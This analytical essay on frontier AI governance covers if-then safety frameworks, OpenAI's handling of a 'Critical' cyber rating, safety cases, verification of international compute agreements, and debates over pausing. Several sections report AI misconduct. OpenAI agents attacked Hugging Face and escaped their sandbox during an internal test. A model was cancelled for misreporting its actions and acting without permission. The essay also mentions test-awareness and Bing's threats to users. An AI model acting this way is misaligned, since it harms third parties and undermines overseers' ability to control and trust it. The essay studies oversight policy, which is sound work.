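| OpenAI | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" | No release unless the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower; no further development unless it is "high" or lower |
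| Google DeepMind | The model significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats | The company chooses safeguards case by case; if they are not ready, it stops work or adds other protocols |

All three triggers depend on a word like "substantially", "meaningfully" or "significantly", and unlike Karnofsky's, they don't specify a budget, a time limit or odds. Two honest people could therefore disagree about whether the same test result met a trigger. That mattered little in 2024, when models did badly even on easy tests and so didn't meet the triggers on most readings. Karnofsky warned that easy tests and vague triggers would stop being enough as models improved.

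The companies have since revised these texts. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) announced an update to its framework, which it published that April. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a higher threshold than Karnofsky's. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and weakened its pledge to pause.

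OpenAI's revision left out persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six tripwires. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was treating the harm as reversible, even though people influenced by a very persuasive model might no longer want to reverse it. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation among the risk tiers of its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

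### The "Critical" trigger and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. In cybersecurity, the rating applies to a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The assessment was preliminary, but the company paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release.

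Eleven days later, OpenAI reported further steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was on hold, and much of the work with Astra was still waiting for a more secure environment. The large run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began releasing the model, with full cyber capabilities reserved for a small group of testers.

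OpenAI's timing was good. It acted while it was still unsure, 25 days before it confirmed the rating, which is how a margin should work.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI stopped enough. Under the first version of its framework, the company could not develop a model further while the risk after safeguards was critical. The revised version calls for adequate safeguards during development, which implies that work must wait until they are in place. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new requirements and let the rest continue. That fits both versions if the new safeguards were good enough, but outsiders had to rely on the company's word that they were.

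The response was the weakest part because OpenAI had not settled it in advance. The company writes that it defined stronger security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that it needed an approach which "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". When the trigger applied, OpenAI had defined the danger and had a general duty to guard against it, but it had to work out many details of the response quickly, which if-then commitments are supposed to prevent.

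If OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This rule is a small if-then commitment with an observable trigger, a deadline and a fixed response, which makes it more precise than any of the company triggers in the table. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

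It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the trigger caused. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face attack. Immediately after the attack, before it had the Astra result, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. A developer with no framework might have done much the same that summer.

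OpenAI was also under clear commercial pressure. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reported that Altman was working to make Astra generally available because he did not want to keep powerful models to "a chosen few". OpenAI began the release 27 days after its first announcement.

### Safety cases before training

In September OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before starting a reinforcement learning run at the frontier. The safety case would be a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear industries also use safety cases.

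Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which can't start a frontier run until it has shown why the run is safe, so an inconclusive test weakens its argument. Under an if-then commitment, the developer carries on until a test suggests danger, and an inconclusive test can easily count as permission. A safety case requirement also doesn't need a precise trigger, because it applies to every frontier run.

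IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

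The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's advice that developers avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work. They should use saved versions of the model to attack the sandbox, the sealed environment in which it trains, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them.

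OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be hard. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside the company or by customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the plan would be enough, but thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

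According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by 18 November the company was using safety cases and reviewing safety before each further stage of a model's life. However, everyone who holds a veto in the September plan works for OpenAI. If OpenAI lets METR read a safety case, METR's assessment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run could show an outsider how well that safety case matches what happens in training.

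### A common limit for all developers

OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed triggers that every frontier developer would share. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for developers to agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning.

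To locate the limit he would use perplexity, together with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that was not part of its training. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is

L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions, and e^(−L) is the geometric mean of those probabilities.

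On OpenAI's main dataset, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the mathematical model, and would be about 50% for a model in the next range. A few percentage points may therefore separate one generation of capabilities from the next, so a common limit would need to define the dataset and method very precisely.

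This kind of trigger would cover dangers nobody has thought of. Pachocki admits he doesn't know what the next capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. An ordinary tripwire can't cover such capabilities, because somebody has to name a capability before setting a tripwire for it.

Perplexity has a serious gap, though. It measures the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not what a model gains by learning to reason step by step, as Pachocki himself points out. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, almost three years apart. A limit placed a little beyond GPT-4 would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, so developers would have to rely heavily on the "other measurements".

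Outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores either, because they come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers also train on different data and split text into tokens differently, so the same score can mean different things at different companies. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful. He quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers it to a limit on computing power because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware.

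Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

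Altman and Brockman name a threat, the loss of human control, and a general kind of safeguard. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not specify where the first limit would be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman conceded that the proposal was "a high-level idea" and that "the details will matter a lot", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The proposal so far is an invitation to negotiate and does not commit OpenAI to anything that anyone could test.

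### What the tests miss

Karnofsky concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability. A model that fails a well-run test may still succeed later with extra training or new tools. Tests also miss problems that appear in ordinary use. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Pachocki expects future models to become better at noticing when they are being tested, which would make reassuring results less reliable.

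Supporters can answer that a developer should treat doubt as a positive result. Karnofsky would do this when a model passes a limit eval, because no harder practical test remains, and OpenAI did something similar with Astra. The policy will sometimes hold back a harmless model, but it does deal with uncertainty about a capability that somebody is testing for.

The Hugging Face attack fits the position less well. Astra took no part in it, and no earlier model had a Critical rating, so the agents that carried out the attack were all below the framework's highest level. The problem was how they used the abilities they had. In September, OpenAI decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, also because of its behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and pressed on with tasks without asking for permission.

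If-then commitments can cover a model's behaviour as well as its capabilities. An escape from a sandbox is easier to recognise than the ability to help an amateur build a weapon, and a company could decide in advance which work it would stop after an escape. But a behaviour trigger applies only after the model has misbehaved, so it gives less margin than a capability trigger.

Karnofsky also argues that preparing for one threat partly prepares a company for others, including unforeseen ones, because many threats call for the same safeguards, above all strong protection of model weights. He accepts that if-then commitments work poorly for some risks, especially harms that build up through many small incidents.

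### Who decides that a trigger applies

Altman and Brockman write that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Every framework so far has required it, and the developer usually does the judging. OpenAI consulted outside experts about Astra but made the decision itself. If it had reached the opposite conclusion, outsiders would have had little evidence to support an objection. The company decided against its own short-term interest, although rating a model Critical also advertises how powerful it is.

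Safeguards leave as much to judgment as triggers do. A developer that has to show "sufficient" protection can lower its standard when a release date approaches. Red teams reduce this freedom because they either break a safeguard or fail to. But someone still has to decide how skilled the team should be and how much time it gets.

Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough. In 2024 he sketched three stages in which companies would experiment for a year or two, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and governments would then turn the proven rules into law. Parts of the second stage have begun. Embedded evaluators have started work, and Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. That body could write common triggers and replace words like "meaningfully" with numbers. But the three companies would still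 be writing their own rules unless they gave outsiders real power in the body.

METR has published its disagreement with Anthropic's reasoning about risk. Evaluators could use the access they already have to publish any disagreement with a developer's declaration that a model is below a threshold. A stronger arrangement would let either the developer or the evaluator invoke the trigger, and require both to agree before work resumed.

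## The case for preparing agreements and inspection tools now and deciding in the crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London international affairs institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will sign anything binding about frontier AI until a crisis makes refusing too damaging. They think better-designed summits can't break the deadlock, because the United States and China put national advantage first and international institutions lack the power to enforce rules. They want officials to prepare texts, powers and tools now, and to decide in the crisis which ones to use.

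Their main historical claim is that governments in a crisis mostly use existing mechanisms, such as a legal mandate or an international forum, and rarely create new ones. The opportunity is also short, because attention shifts and opponents regroup. If nobody has drafted the agreements or trained the inspectors before the crisis, it may be too late to start.

### Draft agreements and emergency powers

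Chatham House sets three requirements for an off-the-shelf agreement:

1. The core is fixed. States have settled the scope, the main obligations, the wording and the means of implementation, and have agreed in general terms how to handle compliance and enforcement.
2. The rest is adaptable. The text consists of modules for different sectors, actors and institutions, so that governments can pick those that fit the crisis and amend them later.
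3. Those who will carry it out are ready to use enforcement mechanisms that already exist, alone or alongside new ones.

A fixed core is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis of deadlock, because states that can't agree on binding rules may not agree on a draft of them either. Chatham House's answer is for officials to agree on a text first, then formally adopt it and put it into force in separate steps. Hard questions about enforcement, sovereignty and who bears the costs can wait for those later steps. This makes drafting easier but leaves the most disputed questions for when negotiators have the least time.

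Some preparation does not require a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to a market shock caused by AI. The United Nations office for digital technology could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders.

Chatham House wants governments to create domestic contingency powers that take effect automatically when a pre-defined trigger occurs. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict their operations, and open channels to other governments. Courts and strict transparency rules would limit the use of these powers. Governments would also agree on "red lines", the types and levels of risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would start a predetermined response, such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. Developers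 would build in the means to shut a model down.

Suppose a law let a regulator suspend a developer's training runs for 72 hours after a model escaped from its sandbox. The regulator could act without a new vote in parliament, but only if parliament had already passed the law and defined an escape. This automatic power is therefore an advance commitment by the government, and a vague trigger would cause the same problems as one in a company's safety framework. The only decision left for the crisis would be what happens after the 72 hours.

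### The ozone layer, Chernobyl and steam boilers

Chatham House's example of an off-the-shelf text is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons. These are refrigerants that warm the climate. A US-led draft was ready years before governments reached political agreement, and Chatham House credits the draft with speeding up the deal.

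The amendment is weak evidence about crises, though, because no disaster preceded it. The United States, Canada and Mexico proposed a phase-down in 2009 and kept submitting revised versions, but the parties still took seven years to agree. Much of the bargaining was about who would cut first. Most rich countries had to start in 2019, while most developing countries had until 2024 to freeze their use, and India and some others had until 2028. Countries can keep a draft ready until there is political will to adopt it, but they still have to negotiate how to share the burden.

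The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident supports the claim better. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Government experts negotiated two conventions in about four weeks that summer, and members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted them on 26 September. One requires states to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other organises emergency assistance. The experts could build on non-binding IAEA guidelines, issued in 1984 for assistance and in 1985 for reporting accidents and exchanging information. The notification convention came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

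Chatham House also credits the IAEA with providing a place to negotiate, and writes that Cold War tensions had previously blocked binding conventions. But both conventions deal with what states do after an accident. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the safety of the power plants, did not follow until 1994. An AI crisis might likewise lead within months to a duty to report incidents, while limits on training might take years longer.

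Technical knowledge about steam boilers came well before effective rules. Boilers on American steamboats exploded often in the early 19th century. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated the causes with federal money and recommended regulation in 1836. Congress passed a law in 1838 that required inspections but gave inspectors no clear standards, and passengers kept dying. Congress didn't set up an effective system, with pressure tests and licensed engineers, until 1852, after another series of disasters. Effective rules for factory boilers came even later. Massachusetts wrote strict ones in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

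In this case preparation had little effect until repeated disasters had killed enough people. The country could survive each explosion and learn from it, but people who expect AI to cause a much larger catastrophe doubt that there will be as many chances to learn.

### Were the cases picked for success?

Chatham House studied three crises in detail: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It chose them to differ in global impact and type of response. It counts the response to COVID-19 as a failure, so it did not pick only successes.

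When the financial crisis began, central banks and finance ministries already had staff, data and emergency powers. New rules followed, including higher capital requirements for banks. Regulators now also score the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and an extra capital requirement. This pre-defined trigger works, although regulators introduced it after the crisis. Countries with little say in the negotiations had the new rules imposed on them.

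Chatham House attributes the success in 2008 to four conditions: the harm hit all major economies, capable institutions existed, experts understood the causes, and a few authorities could act quickly. Governments can build institutions and give them authority in advance, and research can improve understanding, but governments can't ensure that a crisis will hurt every major power equally. Because all four conditions were present, the 2008 case can't show how much preparation contributed.

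WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the UK's health service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response, but an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack led to reforms within Britain but very little international regulation, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms.

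COVID-19 is the hardest case for this position. The World Health Organization had a procedure for declaring an emergency and used it in January 2020. Governments still responded separately, and the official death toll passed 7 million. Chatham House blames a weak organisation without enforcement powers, distrust of experts and disputes over the origin of the virus. The Pandemic Agreement that countries adopted in 2025 still leaves important parts non-binding or missing. Before the pandemic, governments had prepared a procedure but had given nobody the power to make countries follow it. The response to an AI crisis could easily fail in the same way if countries disputed which system caused the harm and who was running it.

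A stricter test would compare similar crises with and without preparation. It would also count drafts that nobody used when a crisis came, which are easy to overlook because they leave little trace. Chatham House did neither, so its claim rests on plausible examples. Chernobyl is probably the best example because we know what existed beforehand and how quickly the experts turned it into law.

### What inspectors would have to show

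A pause or speed limit for AI needs something that inspectors can count, and most proposals choose chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing follows the rules, which means checking that a model came from the training its developer describes and produced the reported test results. They must also confirm that no computing went undeclared, by accounting for the use of all known data centres and finding any hidden ones.

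*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for known data centres called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a forbidden training run takes 5 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips supplies 7.2 million in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 6.5 million of these, the remaining 700,000 are far too few for the run. But eight such data centres would together have 5.6 million unverified chip-hours, which is enough, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unverified chip-hours across a whole country.

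Inspectors could verify an entry by repeating part of the computation in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit the flow of data between groups of chips to a rate that is high enough for answering users' questions but too low for training a large model across the groups.

Hidden chips are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the proposed measures concern chips that inspectors already know about. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips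 today would take about 1,100 in two years, and a satellite might not find them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an inspection system do.

Limits on research would be harder still to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, from whistleblowers to automated code reviews. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers who want to advance frontier AI need more chips, which makes them easier to find.

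Hidden chips are a strong reason to start some preparation now. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments could track new chips from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. Every year without tracking adds chips to that search. They report that the research group Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. But somebody has to require manufacturers and buyers to report, so this part of the preparation does bind them before a crisis.

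### Years of research or inspectors in the building

Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they studied need years of research before anyone can use them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states couldn't verify rules for computing in data centres today but could after a few years of serious effort. They judge that even after five years of such work, states could only "maybe" verify agreements to detect and respond to emergencies in AI systems, which is worrying for people who plan to decide during an emergency.

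The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that an agreement does not have to wait for research. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work throughout each other's frontier laboratories. They would question staff, inspect hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything. The companies already keep most of these records, and AI agents could help search them. Inspectors could then check compliance with fairly detailed rules, for example by looking at the largest computing jobs to see whether AI systems were developing their successors on their own.

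| Method | Estimated lead time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit declared data centres and count chips | None | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Inspectors throughout a laboratory | "Rapidly implemented"; no figure | AI Frontiers |
| Telling what chips are doing from their power use and data traffic | Under 2 years to develop, then months to years to make the equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
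| A secure processor in a tamper-proof case, added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including replacement of the old stock | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that can run a model but not train one | At least 2 years, then mass production | Scher and Thiergart |
| Rules for computing in data centres | "Within a few years" of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

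The estimates differ mainly because the proposals protect secrets to different degrees. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement must work even for military and intelligence uses of AI, without exposing them. Most of the slow methods serve that purpose by letting a machine confirm that a country follows the rules without showing an inspector the model or the data. AI Frontiers would let inspectors see both. It argues that companies would lose little by this, because staff change jobs and spies can steal the companies' secrets anyway.

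This is a weak point in the proposal, because a government may suspect that a rival steals some of its secrets and still refuse to hand over the rest. Wilkinson and colleagues consider it impossible for China to accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. AI Frontiers also compares its plan to the American and Soviet inspectors who counted nuclear warheads by hand. But an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, whereas reading a laboratory's code shows how it trains its models. Scher mentions a closer precedent, the full-time inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978, though they work for their own government.

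"Rapidly" is probably optimistic too. Anthropic took 33 days just to announce terms for six friendly evaluators from its own country. Governments would have to find hundreds of inspectors who understand AI research, security-vet them, and train them. They could do much of this before a crisis, and it would cost far less than new chips. Whistleblower programmes are another cheap first step. Neither measure would reveal a secret data centre that nobody reports, which is why AI Frontiers also proposes auditing the chip manufacturers.

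### How cheaper inspection extends a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how the cost of inspection affects an agreement between two countries to pause, when each could gain by secretly continuing. The pause holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from the deal.

Chips keep accumulating during the pause, even if nobody uses them to improve AI, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheat could catch up. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The shorter this period, the more monitoring it takes to catch a cheat in time. Below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the deal is worth.

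| Condition in Gan's example | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Standard monitoring cost | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also commit to safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |

Gan presents these figures as an illustration based on assumed gains and costs, and the direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. If better tools halve the cost of inspection, they add about 13 months to the pause, so government spending on research before a crisis could lengthen the pause afterwards. But even then the pause would last little more than half as long as the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test case. His cost estimates also leave out the security risk of letting a rival look inside a lab, which may be the biggest drawback of whole-lab inspection.

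### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter that takes this position. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace the automated development of AI. They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that society may need the option to buy time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools to coordinate a slowdown don't exist yet.

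SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a first-evening count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). He found xAI's absence conspicuous.

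Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI had called in June for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed.

The letter drew wide support partly because signers didn't have to agree that AI should slow down now, or say what would justify slowing down later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether or when that would happen, but that having no plan would be negligent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, objected that the wording plays down the danger. Mowshowitz agreed in part, but thought fewer people would have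 signed a letter with stronger language.

The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down. They are weaker evidence of what the companies would do with that option, since the letter's signers direct their request to the government and ask nothing of their employers.

### Preparation as a substitute for commitment

Preparation seldom binds anyone, so a developer can endorse the letter, continue at full speed, and say it supports pacing. A government can pay for research on inspection and consider the matter dealt with.

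Supporters of preparation can reply that the alternative to a draft treaty is usually no treaty, because governments that won't sign a binding text may still fund a draft and some tests. This argument is convincing for agreements between rival states but less so for companies. By November, after an attack that did little damage, Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed agreements with outside evaluators. Companies can evidently commit themselves before a crisis if the pressure is strong enough, so preparing an international agreement is a poor excuse for a developer to make no commitments of its own.

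Governments could also commit to specific preparations. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat the inspection methods. A government could promise to run a trial inspection in a real data centre by a fixed date and publish the result. That promise would be far easier to get than a promise to pause, and if the trial failed, researchers would still have time to improve the method.

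The prepared text may also be wrong for the crisis that occurs. Negotiators under pressure will be tempted to adopt whatever draft already exists, even if it deals with a different danger. Many proposals limit the computing power used to train a model, which is fairly easy to define and check. Scher and Thiergart call training compute a highly imperfect proxy for risk, because a model can also become dangerous through later training or the way people use it. A treaty on very large training runs would do little against a small model that had copied itself onto thousands of ordinary computers.

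Chatham House's modules are meant to deal with this, and its researchers also recommend exercises in which officials practise with invented crises. These could show which modules are missing, but officials would still have to choose among them within days and with poor information, so it would be sensible to set an early review date for any text adopted in a crisis. The review would need to pay particular attention to the rate of inspection, because in Gan's example monitoring that is enough in the first month is too low a year and a half later.

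## The case for waiting for evidence

Officials who draft an agreement before a crisis may prepare for the wrong crisis, and a developer that binds itself early can make the same mistake. People who favor waiting think this risk justifies delaying binding limits until researchers know which dangers are real and which measures work.

The position has a mixed group of supporters. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and wrote that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both men and gives the fullest reply to them. More recently, Stratechery's *Hugging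 Face* dismissed Amodei's pacing plan as unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest account of this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did. Narayanan writes in his slides on the paper that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". If that is right, governments have time to watch what happens and adjust.

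### Resilience instead of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience while waiting for evidence. Resilience is a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Software testers, for example, have long had tools that find security flaws at a scale no person can match. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. A terrorist who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen synthetic biology orders and track dangerous materials, which helps whether the advice came from a model or a textbook.

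*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same authors, argues that a restriction needs special justification if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the case for the restriction has to be. The paper also argues that restrictions gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

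This programme deals better with misuse than with accidents at a developer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer could misuse them. Better defences at Hugging Face might have limited the damage but would not have made OpenAI's test safer. Resilience also takes years of public spending, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little about it. If governments neglect resilience while they wait to restrict developers, neither measure will protect the public.

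### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer while it is new, but nobody yet knows its effects well enough to decide how to steer it. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in it and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. Early in the 20th century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

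A rule written in the early years of cars might have dealt well with dust but done nothing about traffic deaths or air pollution. Supporters of waiting fear that today's AI rules will likewise miss the more serious problems. Their opponents point out that cities became hard to change once they had been built around cars.

Collingridge concluded that decisions should be easy to correct, which doesn't settle whether to act early or late. Much depends on how quickly AI becomes hard to control. If businesses adopt it over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, waiting a few years would do little harm. If developers are about to automate their own research, they may not be able to change course easily for much longer. Anyone could see the dust that cars raised, but a frontier developer may be the only one to see the first signs of a dangerous model.

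### Rules that aim at the wrong danger

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate speculative risk with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of a catastrophically misaligned AI is also speculative, since research may show that the true risk is zero. They give little weight to current estimates of its probability because forecasters have no record comparable to the past car accidents that insurers can count, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

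A wrong guess can also make other dangers worse. Suppose a government allows only a few licensed companies to build powerful models. This may help if the main danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence. But if the main danger is criminals exploiting flaws in AI products, the rule could increase it, because many products would depend on the same few models and one flaw would expose all of them. Microsoft Windows had this problem in the 2000s, when its dominance made it a target for worms, programs that spread from computer to computer.

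In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, Klonick (2026) sees the same mistake in the reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, two members of Congress presented the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick, a law professor, thinks the bill treats the problem as a machine that is too powerful. In her view, the incident showed that a company had disabled its own safeguards and set up its containment badly. But the bill would also require developers to report safety incidents, which she supports, and this weakens her example.

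Casper and colleagues reply that people who wait for evidence will guard against the wrong danger too, because the available evidence is biased. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and companies publish what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what went wrong. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

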